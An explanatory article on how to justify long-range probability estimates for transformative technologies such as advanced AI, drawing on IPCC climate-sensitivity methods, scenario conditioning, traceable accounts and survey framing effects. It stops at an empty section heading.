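# How to justify a long-range probability estimate for a transformative technology

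## What a long-range probability estimate claims

A long-range probability estimate is a statement of how likely an event is to happen by a date years or decades away, such as "a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040". Forecasters often make them about transformative technologies, those that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments, investors and research laboratories use these estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The estimates come from expert surveys, betting markets, trend lines and mathematical models. Forecasts of advanced AI have the fullest public record of assumptions, errors and revisions.

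The *milestone* is the event whose probability is being estimated, and a forecaster should define it so that people could later agree whether it has happened. Justifying the estimate means giving other people reason to rely on it, which requires knowing what it claims. The headline figure is only a small part of that claim.

### A distribution over dates

Anyone who gives 50% by 2040 must also have some probability in mind for other years, such as 2030 and 2070. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone has happened by the end of year t. F cannot fall as t grows, because a milestone that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. The values of F together make up a probability distribution over dates. "50% by 2040" gives one point on it, F(2040) = 0.5, which makes 2040 the *median*. Other percentiles give other points; the 25th, for example, is the date by which F reaches 0.25.

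In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, one forecaster gave early 2031 as the median for full automation of AI research and development, and mid-2028 as the 25th percentile. This forecast assigns a 25% probability to full automation before mid-2028, 25% to between then and early 2031, and 50% to later or never. It doesn't specify whether that last 50% falls mostly in the 2030s or extends past 2100. The forecaster soon corrected part of the statement and admitted that the underlying views were not very stable on reflection.

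F need not reach 1, because a law or a war may stop the technology, people may lose interest in it, or it may turn out to be impossible. The shortfall is the probability that the milestone never comes, and a forecaster who puts that above 50% has no median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that asked separately whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In spring 2026, members of a standing panel gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and the year it would arrive if it did. The experts' median forecast for that year was 2050.

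A forecast of whether a technology will arrive has to be read together with the forecast of when. If an expert gives an 80% probability of AGI before 2100, and a median arrival year of 2050 if it does arrive by then, the expert's probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The expert's overall median is later, at the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 50%.

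The median also leaves the near future almost entirely open. Here are two invented forecasters at the end of 2026:

| Probability that the milestone has happened | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2031 | 5% | 35% |
| by the end of 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| by the end of 2060 | 90% | 65% |
| ever | 97% | 75% |

Forecaster A believes that the technology needs a series of hard steps that will probably take more than a decade. Forecaster B believes that the current approach will either produce it soon or stall. Both can estimate a 50% chance that the technology arrives by 2040. But for an official deciding whether to pay for safeguards now, the chance of needing them within five years is one in twenty if A is right and more than one in three if B is right.

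The two also diverge as time passes. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. It averages about 1% a year for A and 8% for B from 2027 to 2031, then about 7% for A and 3% for B from 2032 to 2040. If 2031 ends without the milestone and neither has learned anything else, both should lower their original 50% for arrival by 2040, A to 45/95, or 47%, and B to 15/65, or 23%.

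### The forecasts of late 2026

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the end of the century, but they are for different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports that all of its forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project, expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. This means an AI system that a company would prefer to a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Their 50%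 date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher takes over one kind of work inside AI companies, while full automation in the usual sense covers all the work that people do, so one person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040.

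Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree, though, about the probability of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that they soon surpass every human expert. In their discussion, Kokotajlo gave this more than 50% and Erdil gave it 10 to 20%. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems working with a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data could keep finding better methods, each gain speeding up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027 unless the companies slow down, and expects a large acceleration to follow.

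The two told Patel that they did not consider the gap between their probabilities huge, which someone who had seen only "2027" and "2040" would be unlikely to guess. Erdil is more like Forecaster B than Forecaster A, with a median fourteen years away but a sizeable part of the probability within the next three years. Erdil's median has also changed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague put AGI about three decades away.

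### Why a weather forecast is easier to justify

A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so anyone can collect the days given a 70% chance of rain and count how many were wet. If about 70% were, the forecaster is *calibrated*, and people can sensibly rely on the next forecast without knowing any meteorology.

Nobody can do the same for a milestone that happens once. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come due, so nobody has a record on that question. They warn that skill at exact, short-term questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a certain exam by a certain year, may not carry over to a vague question about a distant date. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more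 weight to the judgment of AI researchers or of practised forecasters.

Many short questions about AI do not amount to many independent trials, because the abilities of AI systems tend to rise together. Forecasts made between 2022 and 2026 mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and some of the experts in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggest treating these misses as one big correlated error. Others suspect that the standard method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts a little, works badly for AI in particular. If they are right, forecasts will probably keep coming out too slow, whereas if the misses were one correlated error, the next forecasts could as easily be too fast.

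Research on forecasting mostly tests short-range questions because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result. Gamblers do not want to wait that long for a payout either, which weakens betting markets as a substitute. Even when it comes, a single result settles little. Suppose the milestone arrives in 2038. A forecaster who had given 90% by 2040 assigned that outcome 1.8 times the probability that a forecaster at 50% did, which is weak evidence that the more confident forecaster understood the matter better.

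The terms in a long-range technology forecast may change meaning before the forecast can be checked. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, said that "AGI" made sense when AI systems were narrow and played chess or Go. He thinks the term no longer means the same thing now that systems are fairly general (The Guardian, relayed in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's question will be settled by whether more than half of its panel agrees that AGI exists. That procedure is clear, but the panel members of 2050 may understand AGI differently from those who answered in 2026.

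Technology forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began in the 1960s as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Sarma and colleagues recount that the semiconductor industry then planned around the curve, and Gordon Moore himself later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues made a *conditional forecast*, a probability that holds only if stated circumstances hold. Theirs assumed that nobody deliberately slows development much, but in the same post they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If the companies take that advice and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

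### What a reader may want from a justification

People who ask a forecaster to justify a probability may want to inspect the assumptions, data and calculations behind it. They may want sound reasoning, with good evidence for the assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. Or they may want to know that the forecaster has been right before. A forecast can meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two, and publishing the method guarantees only that people can inspect it.

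The AI Futures Project puts its model online for anyone to examine. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. Events with a 4% probability do happen, and METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so the miss may be smaller than it looks. The team still treated it as a failure of the model. Publishing the model had not prevented the error, but it let anyone search the model for the cause. The team listed several possible causes and reached no firm conclusion.

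A forecast can also be published with only part of its evidence. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the team's new forecast, but outsiders cannot see all of it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as stating that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers can follow how the forecast gets from the 1.7 to 2027, but they have to take part of the evidence for the acceleration on trust.

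A forecaster with a track record can still make a prediction that is hard to check. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and grades them a year later. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, two of last year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. This year's list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so even honest grading can't establish whether that prediction came true. A track record is also evidence only about particular kinds of question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the people with the best results on geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress.

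With no record on the milestone itself, the case for a long-range estimate depends mostly on whether the reasoning is sound, which is the hardest of the three for a reader to judge. A critic can start with the inputs, as Naam does in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares influential forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and concludes that the length of real research tasks AI can complete is growing far more slowly than the forecasts imply. The objection is serious, but it uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration persuaded the AI Futures Project, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

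To settle such disputes, people have to rerun each other's models, look for coding errors and try different assumptions. Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has done this systematically for the influential AI forecasts, most of which come from single teams or individuals. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates as having low robustness. They judge that the field resembles early climate projection, when the stakes were already high and modellers had few chances to check their results.

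## How climate assessment reports support a number decades ahead

Climate scientists began publishing projections of global temperature in the early 1970s, when they had no past successes to cite. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, now assesses their research in reports for governments. The first came out in 1990, and the sixth in parts from 2021. Scientists write each report from published research, and other experts and governments comment on successive drafts. The authors have developed a fairly settled procedure for supporting a statement about the year 2100.

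### Projections that depend on emissions

How warm the world will be in 2100 depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then, which can't be predicted from physics. Climate scientists therefore project the warming separately for several *emission scenarios*, which are possible paths for future emissions. According to Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026), a team building a scenario starts with a story about how society might develop, turns it into numbers, and puts these into a model of the economy, energy and land use. The model calculates emissions, usually up to 2100, and a climate model can then calculate the warming. Warin and Bisson call the scenarios what-if explorations rather than forecasts in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports* (2026).

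In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues calculated the chance that by late this century the world will be more than about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. It was 17% under the lowest-emissions scenario, 83% and 92% under two middle ones, and over 99% under the highest. They made no claim about how probable each scenario was, so their figures don't give a single overall probability. Weighting the four scenarios equally gives about 73%, while putting 70% on the lowest and 10% on each of the others gives 39% from the same physics. A technology forecaster who publishes one unconditional probability has already weighted scenarios in this way, perhaps without noticing.

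### Many models, the same experiments

A climate model calculates how energy, air and water move through the atmosphere and oceans. Low clouds are too small for most models to simulate directly, so modelling teams approximate them in different ways. Two models given the same emissions can project quite different amounts of warming.

Research centres run the same experiments with the same inputs to see how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves, and they share the results in a common format. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) describes the roughly thirty-year-old project that organises this work. According to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science*, the latest round used for that report included runs from around 100 models, built by dozens of groups.

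Climate models are not independent measurements, so the spread of their results is not a margin of error. Sherwood and colleagues point out that modellers know how much the world has warmed so far and which answers their peers consider normal. Modellers may have discarded plausible models that fell outside the accepted range, which would make the spread too narrow.

Modelling centres could not sustain the old workload of shared experiments, so the project has drawn up a smaller set, the Assessment Fast Track, to supply the next IPCC reports.

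### When authors may state a probability

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the rules for two scales that IPCC authors use. *Confidence* is a graded judgment of how good the evidence for a finding is and how far it agrees. *Likelihood* is a probability range for a finding, expressed by a fixed word.

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent kinds of good evidence point the same way. From these ratings they judge their confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels do not stand for probabilities. They did in the fourth report, but IPCC's *Annex A* records that the new rules removed the numbers. An outside review in 2010 had recommended against using the confidence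 scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

The likelihood scale does stand for numbers:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
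| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms for use when appropriate.*

The sixth report's authors kept this scale, as IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* confirms.

Whether authors may state a probability depends on how much they know. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they should describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they may add a level of confidence. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible. To state a probability for an event, or a full probability distribution, they should have high or very high confidence.

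Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. The same warning applies to "50% by 2040", which may come from a careful calculation or from having no idea.

### From a finding back to its evidence

Every important finding needs a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, how far it agrees, what the authors assumed, and how they combined it all.

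The sixth report's estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is a good example. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) states in its summary that this warming is very likely between 2 and 5°C, and cites a section that explains where each end of the range came from. A table in that section points to four more, one for each kind of evidence. A reader who doubts the 5°C can find out in a few minutes that it depends partly on a fairly new method, and that the authors trust the upper end of the range less than the lower one.

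In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view, become too sure of it, and stick too closely to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment before any discussion. They add that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works.

### Climate sensitivity, from 1979 to 2021

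*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that eventually results from doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but did not say how likely the true value was to lie in that range. The IPCC's fifth report, in 2013, gave the same range and called it "likely". The sixth report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The likely range was half as wide as before, mostly because scientists could now rule out low values.

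Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.93 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. Each degree of warming increases the planet's energy loss to space by about 1.3 watts per square metre. Warming stops when the extra loss matches the added heating, so the basic estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, is 3.93 / 1.3, or about 3°C.

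The 1.3 is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how clouds respond to warming. The sensitivity would be 4.4°C if it were 0.9 and 2.3°C if it were 1.7. An error of 0.4 therefore moves the sensitivity about twice as far up as down, which helps explain why scientists find high sensitivities harder to exclude than low ones.

Sherwood and colleagues estimated the sensitivity from three kinds of evidence:

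- the processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds and water vapour
- the warming that people have recorded since the nineteenth century
- past climates, mainly the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago

For each possible value of climate sensitivity, the researchers worked out how probable each kind of evidence would be if that value were true, and multiplied these probabilities together. They then multiplied the result by a *prior*, the probability they gave that value before looking at the evidence, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all the values added up to 1.

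Suppose the recorded warming is one fifth as probable with a climate sensitivity of 1.5°C as with 3°C, and the same is true of the evidence from the ice age. Together, the two lines of evidence divide the odds of 1.5°C against 3°C by 25, but only if their errors are unrelated. If one mistake could produce both results, the second adds much less.

The team therefore looked for errors that could affect more than one kind of evidence. Most of those they thought of would push two estimates in opposite directions or have little effect. A more serious one was that models might get the pattern of ocean warming wrong, which could distort both the estimates of cloud effects and the interpretation of recent warming. Using only these two kinds of evidence, the team got a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.9°C if their errors were unrelated, and 2.1 to 7.4°C if they shared the error about ocean warming.

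They also repeated the whole calculation with pieces missing or changed:

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without climate processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without recorded warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without warm past climates | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| All evidence, but a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally probable | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
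| That prior, without climate processes | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

Changing the prior raised the top of the 66% range to 4.5°C, and dropping all the evidence from past climates, both cold and warm, raised it to 4.6°C. The team considered the two calculations without climate processes too extreme to be plausible, since they discard much of what scientists know about how the climate works. The team based its limits on the other calculations in the table and concluded that the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

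Readers who distrust the statistics can instead use the paper's list of what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be very low or very high. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less would require clouds to dampen warming, although satellites and detailed models suggest otherwise. It would also require air pollution to have cooled the planet hardly at all, the ice age to have been less cold than the evidence indicates, and the earlier warm period to have been less warm. There are a few alternatives to these conditions, but they are about as surprising.

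Forster and colleagues drew on this work and added a fourth kind of evidence. Across many models, some things that scientists can observe today correlate with sensitivity, so the observations help narrow down the real value. The best estimates from the four kinds of evidence all fell between 2.4 and 3.5°C. They settled on a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, then used a rough but transparent method to set the likely range. They put each end about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding end of the very likely range, rounding to half a degree.

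The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave its 5°C upper limit for climate sensitivity only medium confidence because the evidence couldn't rule out higher values. The IPCC's guidance on uncertainty asks for high confidence before authors state a probability, but the report stated one anyway and labelled the limit as medium confidence.

### Why the authors did not average the models

By the sixth report, the sensitivities of the climate models themselves had become too poor a guide to simply average, though they had been the main evidence in the first three reports. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, says in Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* that about 20% of the newest models warm by 5°C or more when carbon dioxide doubles. The average of the newest models warms about 25% faster than the world has over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models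 with observations*.

Some of these models became more sensitive because modellers corrected known errors in how the models represented clouds outside the tropics. The range of sensitivities across models also widened, from 2.1–4.7°C in the previous generation to 1.8–5.6°C in the newest.

Forster and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid counting the same information twice. Scientists already use climate models to interpret ice age temperatures, recent warming and the behaviour of clouds, so if the estimate had also included the models' own sensitivities, a flaw in the models would have affected it twice. They also found that the most sensitive models tended to fit past temperatures less well, but still thought these models useful for studying the effects of very high warming, which nobody can rule out.

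The IPCC projected future temperatures by combining model results with observed warming. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that this made things difficult for people who study rainfall or local extremes, because they can't use an adjusted global temperature. Hausfather and others proposed using only the models whose shorter-term warming is realistic. This gives about the same global projections and keeps most of the models.

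### How old climate projections turned out

Climate models from the 1970s are far too crude to use now, but they are old enough that we can check their projections. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections with what happened after they were published. A search for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide found 14 projections in 11 papers, and the first three IPCC reports supplied one each. Each comparison covers 16 to 40 years, from publication to 2017 or to the year the projection ended.

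A projection may be wrong because the modellers misunderstood the physics or because they assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, the team used *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. They compared the warming (ΔT) with the increase in forcing (ΔF), and scaled the result to 3.7 watts, roughly the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

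implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, and the world warmed by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high. But both cases imply 0.5°C of warming per watt, or 1.85°C for a doubling of CO₂, which adds about 3.7 watts. The whole error therefore came from the assumed emissions.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that a 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. When the team compared implied warming instead, 14 were consistent.

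The most famous of the projections was published by James Hansen and colleagues in 1988 and presented in testimony to the US Congress. They described Scenario B, the middle of their three scenarios, as perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The warming it projected for a given change in radiative forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance caused by such gases, was consistent with observations.

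The team also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting no change scores 0.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied warming |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
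| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell predicted the temperature very well, partly by luck. Several models of the time ignored the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, so they predicted too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors largely cancelled. Anyone who checked only the temperature would have trusted Mitchell's model more than Hansen's.

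The result of 14 out of 17 is good evidence that climate modellers understood the main processes early, at a time when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because five of the projections come from two papers by Hansen and colleagues, and over the shorter periods the uncertainty is so wide that a mediocre projection could pass.

### Problems with the wording and the scenarios

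The IPCC's working groups have not all used the scales in the same way. In the fourth report, according to the IPCC, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, and the group on the effects of climate change used both likelihood and confidence. The group on reducing emissions used neither, and rated only the evidence and agreement.

The 2010 rules reduced the differences but left some confusion. The fifth report states with high confidence that the sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it is very unlikely to be above 6°C. The first statement implies, also with high confidence, that the chance of more than 6°C is at most about a third, so the report seems to give two confidence levels for values above 6°C. Readers have to work out for themselves that the statements are consistent if the authors are very sure that the chance is below a third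 and fairly sure that it is below a tenth.

The likelihood words also cover wide ranges of probability. A reader who saw that 1.5 to 4.5°C was "likely" could reasonably have assumed a one in three chance that the truth lay outside that range. Sherwood and colleagues later put the probability inside it at 93%, and at no less than 82% in any calculation they found plausible, yet "likely" covers all of these figures. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret the words differently depending on how serious the outcome is. They advise authors to give exact ranges or a full distribution when they have enough information.

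It is also a mistake to treat the share of scenarios with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome, because the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. Nappo explains that the IPCC accepts any scenario that covers the basic indicators and is consistent with past observations, with no limit on how many come from one model. If emissions reach zero by 2070 in 60 out of 100 scenarios, and one team submits 50 more in which they do, the share rises from 60% to 73%, although the probability of that outcome has not changed.

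The IPCC does not have its authors choose the scenarios, since governments could then accuse them of favouring particular policies. Nappo thinks this approach leaves out too much of the real uncertainty, and leans towards reform before future reports, but warns that a more selective method would carry political risks.

### What technology forecasters can borrow

The 3°C estimate starts from the balance between the energy entering and leaving the Earth, which physicists understand well. Nobody knows a comparable law that turns computing power into the ability to do research. Climate scientists can also test their ideas against more than a century of temperature records and against evidence of climates from thousands and millions of years ago, and these sources tend to have different errors. The useful record for AI is much shorter, and AI systems' scores on different tests tend to rise together.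 Experts and governments review every IPCC report, but nobody systematically checks the influential AI forecasts.

A technology forecaster therefore can't expect a range as narrow as the IPCC's. Multiplying together several kinds of evidence about AI as though they were independent would probably make the result look far more certain than it should. The success of old climate models also gives little reason to trust AI forecasts, since it shows only that one group of scientists understood one physical system.

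Much of the procedure would work without the physics, the long record or the reviewers that climate assessments have. A single forecaster can state the conditions behind an estimate, write a traceable account and list what would have to be true for the milestone to come very early or very late. A small team can write down individual estimates before discussing them. It is also easy to drop one kind of evidence at a time and see how much the estimate moves, but a stable estimate is less reassuring for AI. If three trends all come from similar tests, the estimate may barely move when any one is dropped, because the other two contain the same errors.

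Hausfather's test could also work for AI forecasts, if forecasters publish the inputs they assume. In 2026, a forecaster could record how fast they expect computing power to grow and what they expect AI to be able to do at each level of computing power. By 2031, people could check whether computing power had grown as expected and, separately, whether it had brought the expected abilities. A forecast that gives only a date can't be checked this way. Different teams could also run their models with the same assumed growth in computing power, as climate modellers do with emissions, so that any remaining disagreement about dates would come from the models.

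The rule about when to state a probability is harder to adopt. Read strictly, it requires high confidence, which hardly anyone forecasting advanced AI has, so almost no one should publish "50% by 2040". But governments and companies have to plan anyway, and without a published estimate they would probably rely on private guesses that nobody can examine. It seems better to publish the number and state plainly how weak the evidence is, as the Sixth Assessment Report did with the 5°C limit. The drawback is that people will often repeat the number without the warning.

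The outside reviewers of 2010 also said that authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes. Technology forecasters have no good excuse for ignoring this condition, since following it takes careful wording rather than better evidence.

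## Defining the milestone and the conditions

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, and 22.3% said it already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. That definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how to check, so researchers who know the same AI systems can disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

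### What the wording has to settle

A usable milestone specifies what the AI must be able to do and by what date, how people will test it, and who decides whether it has passed. It should also state whether the AI only has to exist, or must also be in use or have changed the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question, which produced the experts' median of 2050, specifies most of the milestone and its conditions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A majority of the panel decides whether the definition has been met, and the deadline is 2100.

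The standard is how well professionals worked in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard would rise as people worked with better AI, and an AI might never reach it. The cost limit rules out a system that costs a million dollars a day to do an accountant's job. "Commercially available" rules out a system that a company uses only internally.

The definition's weak point is that it gives thresholds but no set of tasks to test them on, so panel members will have to vote on their overall impression. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires higher performance and sets no cost limit.

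Using a panel as the judge can also change what a number means. In an earlier survey, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and still think it has almost no chance of being the majority view. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

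### Existence, use and effects

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages:

- *capability existence*, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it
- *operational deployment*, when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working
- *societal transformation*, when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states

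A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The delay between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software spreads faster and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

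Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives separate estimates for ability and use. It gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. Adding the two medians gives 2044, but the median date for actual use is probably later, because medians don't generally add and both estimates give substantial probability to very late dates.

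The stage that matters depends on the decision. A dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, so safety rules have to be tied to the first stage, while education policy can be left until there are signs of the third. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 policy exercises recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

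### One survey, two dates

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the wording of a question can matter. It collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Some estimated the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the arrival of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

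| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which may differ from the median of the years in which the individual curves reach 50%.

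The 69-year gap is hard to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that the survey assigned people to the two questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires deployment as well as capability, but the question explicitly excluded adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they note that people in the full-automation group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well make full automation seem further off.

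The form of the question changed the estimates even when the milestone stayed the same. Half of the researchers gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's, or about 2040 and 2057. Sarma and colleagues put the usual effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years.

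Any single date from a survey is therefore uncertain by a decade or so for reasons unrelated to AI. The published 2047 combines both forms of the question, and using only one would have produced a quite different year. Forecasters can check their own estimates for the same problem. Someone who names 2045 as the 50% date, but on another day gives a 30% chance by 2045, doesn't yet have a settled estimate to justify.

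Comparisons over time are safer when the wording stays the same. The 50% date for every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, about as much as the framing effect, but both surveys used the same two wordings. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### Where expert opinion stands

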